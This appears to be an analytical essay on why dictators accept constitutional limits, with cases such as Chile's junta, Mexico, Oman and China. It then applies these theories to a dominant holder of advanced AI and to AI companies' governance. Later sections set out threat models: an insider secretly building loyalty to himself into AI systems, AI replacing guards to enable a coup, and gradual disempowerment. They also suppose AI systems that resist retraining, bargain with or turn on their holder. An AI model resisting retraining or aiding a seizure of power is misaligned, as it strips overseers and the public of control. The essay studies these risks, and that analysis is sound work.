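Once he has won, though, Myerson assumes that the ruler can govern without the captains until the next challenger arrives, because the islanders obey whoever they all recognise as ruler. This is Hume's idea about opinion, and Myerson also cites Hardin for it. Keeping the whole 90 until the next challenger defeats him is worth 360 to the ruler, while paying the captains and staying in power for longer is worth only 100. The captains can work this out before the first battle, so none of them fights for him and he never becomes ruler.

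The leader can solve this problem by bringing his captains together in a court, where each learns how the leader treats the others. This works only if the captains can do more than complain.

| What the court does if the ruler stops paying | What cheating is worth to him | What paying is worth to him | Do the captains trust him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons him when the next challenger arrives | 360 | 100 | No |
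| Removes him at once | 0 | 100 | Yes |

Just before the first battle, a leader with the stronger court has an even chance of a position worth 100, while a leader with the weaker one has no army. So a leader does better by creating a court that can remove him. Myerson uses the term "personal constitution" for the rules that such a court enforces on its leader. A written constitution can gain force in the same way. If a leader repeatedly promised to obey it while recruiting supporters, they may take a violation as a sign that he will cheat them next.

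The court protects only its members, because the ruler can cheat anyone they regard as an outsider without losing their trust. The members also have reason to keep their number small. If the captains governed the island themselves and shared the revenue equally, every new member would get a full share rather than the minimum salary. In Myerson's example, there would be 18 captains with 5 a year each instead of 30 with 2.5. But protection can spread later. Myerson traces the English common law to about 1160, when King Henry II needed to assure the former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Later rulers extended it to many more people.

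Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are awkward cases because both killed many of the people who had helped them. Myerson replies that a tyrant can keep his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, and that such a tyrant's early supporters must have misjudged him. That may be true, but it means a leader can get to power without a court that is able to remove him. Also, in the model, only someone who still has to win has a reason to accept limits. A ruler who already holds power, and whose captains cannot remove him, does better to keep the 90.

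### Chile's four commanders

Chile's military dictatorship is a good test of this reasoning because its leaders recorded their meetings. The political scientist Robert Barros read the transcripts, which a retired officer lent him.

On 11 September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and formed a junta. General Pinochet, the army commander, soon took the presidency, which the four had at first expected to hold in turn. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, argues that the regime was not one man's rule, as most scholars came to see it. In 1974 and 1975 the junta adopted rules that gave Pinochet executive power but left lawmaking to the four commanders, who had to agree unanimously. Each service had its own troops and its own chain of command, so Pinochet could not simply give the other commanders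 orders.

The rules did not protect every commander. In July 1978 Pinochet removed the head of the air force, Gustavo Leigh, who had criticised him, and the navy and police commanders went along. But Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, kept the air force's vote. When Pinochet tried to take over lawmaking as well, the navy and the air force stopped him. Barros interprets the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended this dispute. It gave Pinochet eight more years as president, left the junta unchanged, and scheduled a 1988 vote on whether the commanders' candidate should have the next term.

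The constitution also set up a court that could strike down the junta's laws. In 1985 the court ruled that an independent tribunal had to oversee the 1988 vote. Pinochet was the candidate, and 56 per cent of voters rejected him. That night, before the government admitted it, Matthei told reporters that the opposition had won. By his own account, he also refused to sign a decree that would have given Pinochet emergency powers. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

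Barros concludes that institutions can limit a dictatorship only if power within it is divided. His evidence supports this well, but it also shows that the limits mainly protected the commanders from one another. When they agreed, no court or law stopped them, and their regime killed more than 3,000 people. The 1988 vote did give ordinary Chileans a say. The junta had promised it in 1980, when defeat seemed unlikely. By the time the promise threatened Pinochet's rule, he could not break it without the other commanders.

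Much of the 1980 constitution was meant for later governments. It provided for unelected senators and kept elected presidents from dismissing military commanders, and Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. Albertus and Menaldo report that more than two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under a constitution the outgoing regime had written. Using data from 1875 to 2004, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) also find that dictators who left such a constitution behind were less likely to be punished. These rulers were protecting themselves in case they lost power, much as parties that expect to lose office often favour strong courts.

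South Africa's white government did the same. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo describe the deal it made before the first free election, in 1994. It would share power for five years, and soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who were mostly white, would keep their jobs.

### Which rulers accept limits

A dictator can easily create a court or a parliament and fill it with his friends. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, points out that such bodies will serve whoever appoints their members. She thinks a dictator can make a more believable promise by letting a political party decide who gets government posts. Ambitious people then have a reason to work their way up in the party instead of plotting against him, if they expect the party to last.

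In 1927 Mexico's former president Álvaro Obregón had his allies loosen the constitution's ban on re-election so that he could return to office. He won in 1928 but was assassinated before taking office. The next year his successors founded a party that held the presidency until 2000. They restored the full ban in 1933, and from 1934 every president left after a single six-year term. Each generation of politicians had reason to defend the ban, because it guaranteed that the presidency would become vacant every six years.

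The political scientist Anne Meng studied 46 African countries over the period 1960 to 2010. In *Accessing the State*, she argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other powerful people a share in running the state, and so the means to challenge him. Tanzania and Guinea both had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections soon after independence. Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, handed power to a successor in 1985, and his party still governs. Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in March 1984, and the army seized power within ten days.

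A rival may also attack because he expects his chances to fall. In an invented example, a state yields 10 a year, and a new president's main rival would have a 50 per cent chance of taking it in a coup. The president offers him 5 a year to stay loyal. But in a year's time the president will control the army, the rival's chance will fall to 20 per cent, and an offer of 2 will be enough. The rival can foresee this, so he should strike now. If the president makes him defence minister, with troops of his own, his chance stays at 50 per cent and the president has to keep paying 5.

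A president who is strong from the start faces a rival with only a 20 per cent chance, so he can offer 2 and keep the ministry. Consistent with this, Meng finds that leaders who begin weak are the ones who share power, and that those who do so face fewer coup attempts and stay in office longer than weak leaders who do not. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who dominated Ivory Coast from independence in 1960, added the post of vice-president to the constitution in 1980, never filled it, and abolished it five years later.

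Limits can also disappear when a leader grows stronger. After Mao Zedong's death, China's leaders wanted to prevent another ruler like him, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each left after two terms. In March 2018, with Xi Jinping dominant, the National People's Congress removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two. Even a large ruling group may fail to prevent this, because each member may hope that someone else will take the risk of objecting.

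Even allies strong enough to rebel may struggle to tell when they should. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that a dictator knows better than his allies how much there is to share, and can pretend that there is less. Rebellion is also a crude punishment. Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings in a council or parliament make the ruler's figures easier to check, so allies do not have to threaten a revolt over every suspicion. Such a council can help a ruler who deals honestly with his allies, because it protects him from a mistaken rebellion.

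### Promises to everyone else

Law and Versteeg compared the rights that constitutions promise with the rights that governments respect. They call a constitution a sham if it promises many rights but the government respects few, and weak if it promises few and the government respects few. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* reports that China's constitution was among the 25 worst shams in 1986 and among the 25 weakest by 2006.

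The change may not be progress, because the categories depend on the text as well as on conduct. If two dictators each respect three rights out of fifteen, the one whose constitution promises twelve has a sham constitution and the one whose constitution promises four has a weak one, although their subjects are equally badly off. The lists also rank countries against one another, so a country can leave a list because others got worse.

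Some rulers openly write their power into law. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, which King Fahd issued by decree in 1992, reserved the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder and let the king choose and dismiss his heir. A dictator who promises freedom of speech usually gives up little more than Fahd did, because the people who would benefit cannot make him keep his word.

The promise can still cause him trouble. On 5 December 1965, the holiday that celebrated Stalin's constitution, a few dozen people gathered in Pushkin Square in Moscow to demand an open trial for two arrested writers. One of their placards read "Respect the Soviet Constitution". The constitution had given them a date and a demand that officials found awkward to call treason, and Weingast expects a clear rule to help people in this way. But they were few, and the police broke up the meeting within minutes.

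Officials are a more reliable protection, because a ruler needs them to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) consider officials who could be punished for illegal acts after the ruler falls. These officials will put less effort into orders that violate people's rights. Suppose an illegal policy would be worth 10 to the ruler if fully carried out, and a legal one 7. If officials carry out the legal policy fully but only half of the illegal one, he gets 7 from the legal policy and 5 from the illegal one, so he prefers to obey the law.

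This helps citizens whom the ruler does not need, because he needs the officials he would use against them. However, the officials face a coordination problem. If most of them work hard for the ruler, he will probably stay in power, so each has less reason to fear a later trial. The same legal limit can therefore hold in one dictatorship and fail in another.

### Survival, and the rulers who are missing

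If constitutions help rulers reassure their supporters, the regimes that have them should last longer. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *Dictators as Founding Fathers*, tested this on Latin American dictatorships from 1950 to 2002. They expected a constitution to matter most just after a group takes power, when its members know least about what their leader intends. They found that ruling groups that adopted a constitution and governed under it stayed in power longer. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time and accounted for parties and legislatures.

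*Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* studies constitutional change under leaders of all kinds. Authoritarian leaders who reformed their constitutions more than once stayed in office an average of 10 years longer, compared with four extra years for democratic leaders. Removing term limits cut a leader's risk of losing office by more than 40 per cent.

Part of the 10 years could come from how the groups are defined. Suppose reforms have no effect, but every dictator passes one in his fifth year and another in his tenth. If half of them last four years and the other half fourteen, those with two reforms will have lasted 10 years longer. The figure for term limits is less exposed to this problem, but a president who can remove a term limit, as El Salvador's did in 2025, is probably hard to oust anyway. Albertus and Menaldo tried to account for the similar possibility that secure regimes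 are the ones that write constitutions, using the kind of method Eisenstadt and colleagues used with general strikes. It rests on a similar assumption that is hard to check.

The comparison could also make constitutions look harmful when they help. Suppose insecure dictators last 10 years without a constitution and 15 with one, so they all write one, while secure dictators last 30 years and don't bother. Dictators with constitutions would then last half as long as those without, even though a constitution adds five years to an insecure dictator's rule. Muammar Gaddafi abolished Libya's constitution in 1969, never adopted a permanent one, and ruled for 42 years. Latin America had few rulers with as much oil money and as little need for taxpayers, so a study of that region provides little evidence about rulers like him.

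Even if constitutions help a ruler only when he depends on others, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find that rulers without such dependence govern worse. The economies of institutionalised dictatorships grow about as fast as those of democracies, while dictatorships built around one person do worse, with less private investment, poorer public services and more conflict. Most of that loss falls on other people, so a ruler may accept it rather than share power.

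Oman comes close to showing what a ruler writes when nobody can demand anything of him. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 and governed without a written constitution until 1996, serving as prime minister, defence minister and finance minister. The Basic Statute he decreed that year promised rights within the limits of the law and left his powers intact. Its most important new rule gave the royal family three days after his death to choose a successor. If the family could not agree, officials would open a sealed letter in which Qaboos had named one.

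When Sultan Qaboos of Oman died in January 2020, the family at once opened the letter naming his choice of successor and accepted his cousin Haitham. Qaboos could no longer reward or punish anyone. The succession rule held because it gave the family a name to agree on, as Hardin would expect. A year later Haitham decreed a new statute that made his eldest son the heir.

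## What each account predicts for a dominant holder of advanced AI

Oil money freed Qaboos from depending on taxpayers, but he still needed soldiers, police officers and clerks. Advanced AI could let a ruler govern without them too. A dominant AI holder is a person, company or state whose control of advanced AI lets it govern with little cooperation from others. No such holder has existed, so every prediction about the constitution it would write has to be inferred from theories about other rulers.

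### Replacing the guards

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report that AI could let a small group seize a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to go along, and they sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that armies and ministries later use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or design weapons.

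*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route that requires no plot. It argues that states have served their people largely because they depended on them for taxes, work and military service. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI can replace taxes on wages. Automated police and armies cannot refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd, and AI systems may come to draft and apply the law. Each step would look sensible to a government that competes with others or wants to spend less on officials. People might still have the vote after governments had lost most of their reasons to listen to them.

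Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with oil states, as does *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI. *Position* wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In fact, both governments spend heavily on their citizens. Their rulers need little tax, but they want to avoid unrest and still need loyal soldiers. Oil states therefore show only what happens when a ruler stops needing people's money, and we have no example of a ruler who has stopped needing their obedience.

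### A contract that one side may refuse

In *Conflict, Social Order, and Complementarities in Production*, Başer and Le Fur (2024) model how two groups' need for each other affects their consent to a social contract. They call the paper a work in progress. Their simulations support all of its results, but they have proved only special cases. The paper does not discuss AI.

Each group divides its resources between producing and fighting. Without a contract, a group's share of total output equals its share of all the resources used for fighting. With a contract, nobody fights, and a market pays each group for what its resources add to production. Both groups have to consent, and either will refuse if it expects to get more by fighting.

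If neither group can produce anything without the other, both will consent only if they have equal resources. If one group's contribution can fully replace the other's, the model implies that each group needs at least a quarter of the resources. Between these extremes, the contract can survive more inequality.

Başer and Le Fur's example of replacement is the Luddites, the skilled English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Machines and unskilled labour could do their work, so their wages fell and they turned to violence. AI that can do most jobs would put many more people in that position. Suppose a holder has 90 units of resources, everyone else has 10, and both sides' resources are equally productive. In the last row of the table, the holder also has weapons that make each unit it spends on fighting 100 times as effective, which is not part of the model.

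| | Holder gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|
| Social contract | 90 | 10 |
| Fighting, with equally effective force | 47 | 22 |
| Fighting, with the holder's force 100 times as effective | 84 | 3 |

When both sides' force is equally effective, the others refuse the contract because they do better by fighting over the holder's wealth. When the holder has automated weapons, both sides accept it. But the model allows only one contract, and a holder who could choose the terms could offer the others 4, which is still better than the 3 they would get by fighting. The model also assumes that the contract binds both sides once they sign. Hardin would ask who makes the holder keep it after the others have stopped fighting.

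### Three situations

The table applies the three accounts to a holder who needs nobody, one who still needs some people, and several holders who compete. All the entries are inferences.

| | Contract | Coordination | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder needs nobody | No agreement, so no limits on the holder | Old rules may go on guiding everyone else, but nothing makes the holder follow them | Rules that bind everyone except the holder |
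| Holder needs staff, suppliers or a state | Terms that protect whoever can refuse | Rules that the needed people already expect one another to follow | Terms that follow breakdown values, with losses pushed onto outsiders |
| Several rival holders | A treaty among the holders | A treaty built on something familiar, such as existing borders | A treaty that favours whoever is ahead |

### A holder who needs nobody

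Under Nash's bargaining rule, if the others would get nothing alone, they end up with half of what their cooperation adds.

| Total with cooperation | What the holder would get alone | What the others get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 5 |

When the holder's breakdown value is 10, the others get nothing, because the holder has no reason to bargain with them. The last row shows that people could become richer while their share almost disappears. This would require their cooperation to keep adding something, even if it was little compared with what AI produced.

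Under Moe's theory, people other than the holder could also lose what they already have. Suppose they could live on their own land and produce 2 units a year from it, and the land would be worth 1 unit a year to the holder as a site for power stations. They could pay the holder 1.5 units a year to leave them alone, like the payment that would stop the irrigation agency, and keep 0.5. If the land were worth 3 units a year to the holder, they could not pay enough to keep it.

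The holder probably wouldn't write a new constitution. He could leave the old one in place, with its courts and elections, and let its limits become what Law calls zombie provisions. A governor who refuses to leave office normally fails because other officials ignore him. If AI systems did those officials' jobs and answered to him, his reading of the constitution would take effect. Hardin's theory would still explain why people drive on the same side of the road and use the same money, but it would no longer explain why the ruler is bound.

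People would still acquiesce, but their acquiescence would add very little to the holder's power. How much it added would depend on what the holder would lose by repressing them. If putting down a general refusal would leave the holder 0.2 units worse off, then people's acquiescence is worth 0.2 units to him, and the bargaining rule gives them 0.1. To get even that, they would have to be able to organise a refusal, and Kulveit and colleagues think the state might detect and stop unrest before it began.

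### A holder who still needs some people

A ruler who needs people will not necessarily treat them well. Başer and Le Fur's other example is Russia, where conquests in the sixteenth century left landowners with plenty of land and too few peasants. A free market would have raised the peasants' pay, so the landowners forced them into serfdom. When two groups need each other, the better-armed owners of the plentiful resource have reason to break the contract. People whom a holder of advanced AI needs are safe only if they can leave or refuse together.

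In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had a good breakdown value because Microsoft had offered them jobs. One engineer threatening to leave alone would have changed nothing, but the staff could see one another's names on a letter, so each knew that the others would go too.

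Myerson's model predicts that a holder who depends on insiders will accept limits those insiders can enforce, and that the limits will protect only them. For example, chip makers might get long contracts, engineers a say in the company, and the government a veto over military uses. Everyone else would get promises they couldn't enforce. The limits would last only as long as the holder needed the insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-sale filing of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as a plan to have AI improve its own successors. If a company succeeds at that, threatening to leave will give its engineers much less leverage than it gave OpenAI's engineers in 2023.

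So outsiders have a strong reason to demand limits early. *Position* makes this argument about taxes, which it says governments should adopt before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The limits will be no better than a promise unless someone can still enforce them later.

### Several rival holders

Rival holders might court ordinary people as Myerson's leaders court captains, but only to the extent that ordinary people could help them win. If two holders have an equal chance of controlling 10 units, a group that could raise one holder's chance to 60 per cent is worth 1 unit to that holder, while a group that could raise it by one percentage point is worth 0.1. If machines do all the fighting and all the work, everyone else has nothing to bargain with, however fiercely the holders compete.

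The holders themselves would have good reason to make a treaty, much like Riker's politicians facing a threat. But fast progress makes a treaty fragile. Suppose two holders split 10 units a year equally, and a war would leave only 8 a year for the winner. With even chances, each expects 4 a year from a war, so both prefer peace. Now suppose one of them expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 per cent by next year. The bargaining rule would then give it 2.6 a year. Peace would give it 5 this year and 2.6 in every later year, while fighting now would give it an expected 4 every year, which is more in total by the second year.

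A treaty would therefore probably have to limit how fast each side could improve its AI, as well as divide what the sides have. Companies already face a mild version of this problem. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. If its rivals think the same way, this is an assurance problem, which a common rule could solve. A state could impose such a rule on companies, but rival states have no state above them to do the same.

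### AI systems as the remaining insiders

A holder who has replaced his guards with AI still needs the AI to obey. If he cannot be sure it will, the AI systems are in the same position as the guards in Hume's example. The people who can retrain the AI systems or change their instructions are also insiders, and may be the only humans who still are.

Unlike Hume's guards, thousands of AI guards running the same model would tend to make the same decision, so they would hardly need to coordinate. A ruler who used only one model could therefore lose all his guards at once. He would also find it hard to use people to keep the AI in check, because he would have taken power by making people unnecessary.

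He could also lose control even if his orders are never refused. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares officials who rely on AI with emperors of China's Ming dynasty, who approved in red ink the replies that their secretaries had drafted. An official who overrides the system and is wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. Rulers may therefore keep the right to reject what the system proposes but gradually stop using it.

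AI systems could bargain for something only if they could resist retraining. If the holder can train away a refusal, the systems have no breakdown value. If he can't, they may be the only party whose agreement he needs.

### Rules that AI companies have written

Anthropic has tried to give Claude the role of a guard who might refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately. It trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The document notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help, and says Claude should refuse such help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal assessment in the California Law Review, quotes the clause that extends this duty to cases where "the request comes from Anthropic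 itself".

An article in Lawfare objects that a constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. That is mostly right, since the document instructs Claude and gives the public no rights. But the clause would limit Anthropic if Claude followed it. That limit is weak because Anthropic can rewrite the document whenever it likes. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because nobody yet knows how to write such a document well. This is sensible, but it means the limit depends on somebody noticing and objecting if the company drops it.

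Anthropic's rules for itself are easier to compare with the three accounts because they show who got what. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it created five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide |
|---|---|
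| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters |
| Employees | Vote on certain protections |
| Strategic partners | Mostly nothing |
| The public | One vote a share, in the minority |

Anthropic's trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who are meant to protect its mission of benefiting humanity. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and the agreement governing the trust is not public (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

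Anthropic's plan to give its seven co-founders voting control fits the idea of insiders and outsiders well. The founders needed others to agree, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. Public investors could refuse to buy. People whom Claude may put out of work had no say. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, requires directors to weigh the public's interest against the shareholders', but only shareholders can sue them for failing to. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure that benefit.

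Anthropic depends on Google and Broadcom for computing, yet such strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of bargaining power. They seem to have used their leverage to get money and contracts instead of votes.

OpenAI's restructuring was subject to an outside veto. In December 2024 the company proposed ending its non-profit parent's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control. The company became a public benefit corporation that October, and the non-profit kept the right to appoint its board. Under the terms agreed with the states, directors must put the mission ahead of profit on questions of safety.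 Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune counts only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One of them failed, and another, apparently OpenAI, has had one breakdown.

All of this is weak evidence about a dominant holder, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to being one. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed itself to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers also help to finance it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when the company went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of its stock and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both AI companies have rivals, and both need customers, engineers,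 courts and the goodwill of governments. Their charters therefore suggest that a holder who still needs other people gives real power to those who can refuse to cooperate. They cannot show whether either company would keep these rules if nobody could make it do so.

### Moral aims, legitimacy and doubt

The bargaining rule assumes that a holder cares only about its own share, but a real holder might also care about other people. If AI produced 1,000 units and the holder gave away 1 per cent out of kindness, everyone else would have 10 units between them, as much as the whole economy produced before AI. Mild generosity could therefore matter more to people's lives than any bargain in the earlier examples. This is a strong objection to predicting misery, but a weaker one to predicting that nothing will bind the holder, because the gifts could stop if the holder died or had a change of mind.

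A holder with moral aims might worry about what his successors would do and try to bind them. He would have to give other people the means to stop his successors while those people were still able to use it. Anthropic's founders did something like this when they let a trust choose most of the directors, although they also kept a way to overrule it. None of the three accounts predicts such a choice well. Moe could say the founders did it to reassure investors, staff and regulators, and nobody can rule that out while the company needs all of them.

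A holder might also want people to accept its rule as rightful. That would give people some leverage, because they could withhold their approval, and a holder who wants sincere approval gains little from approval given under threat. But most dictators who wanted to look legitimate wrote promises that required them to give up nothing, and a holder of advanced AI would be better able than any of them to persuade people to approve.

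Doubt about keeping control is probably the most useful of these motives to everyone else, because it appeals to the holder's self-interest. Suppose a holder would have 10 units if its AI systems stayed obedient, but sees a 30 per cent chance that they will turn on it and leave it with nothing. Its breakdown value is then 7. If human overseers could remove the danger, their cooperation would add 3, and the bargaining rule would give them 1.5. The holder would have to give them the power to shut systems down, which would also protect other people as long as the overseers were willing to use it for them. A holder who came to trust its systems completely would no longer need the overseers.
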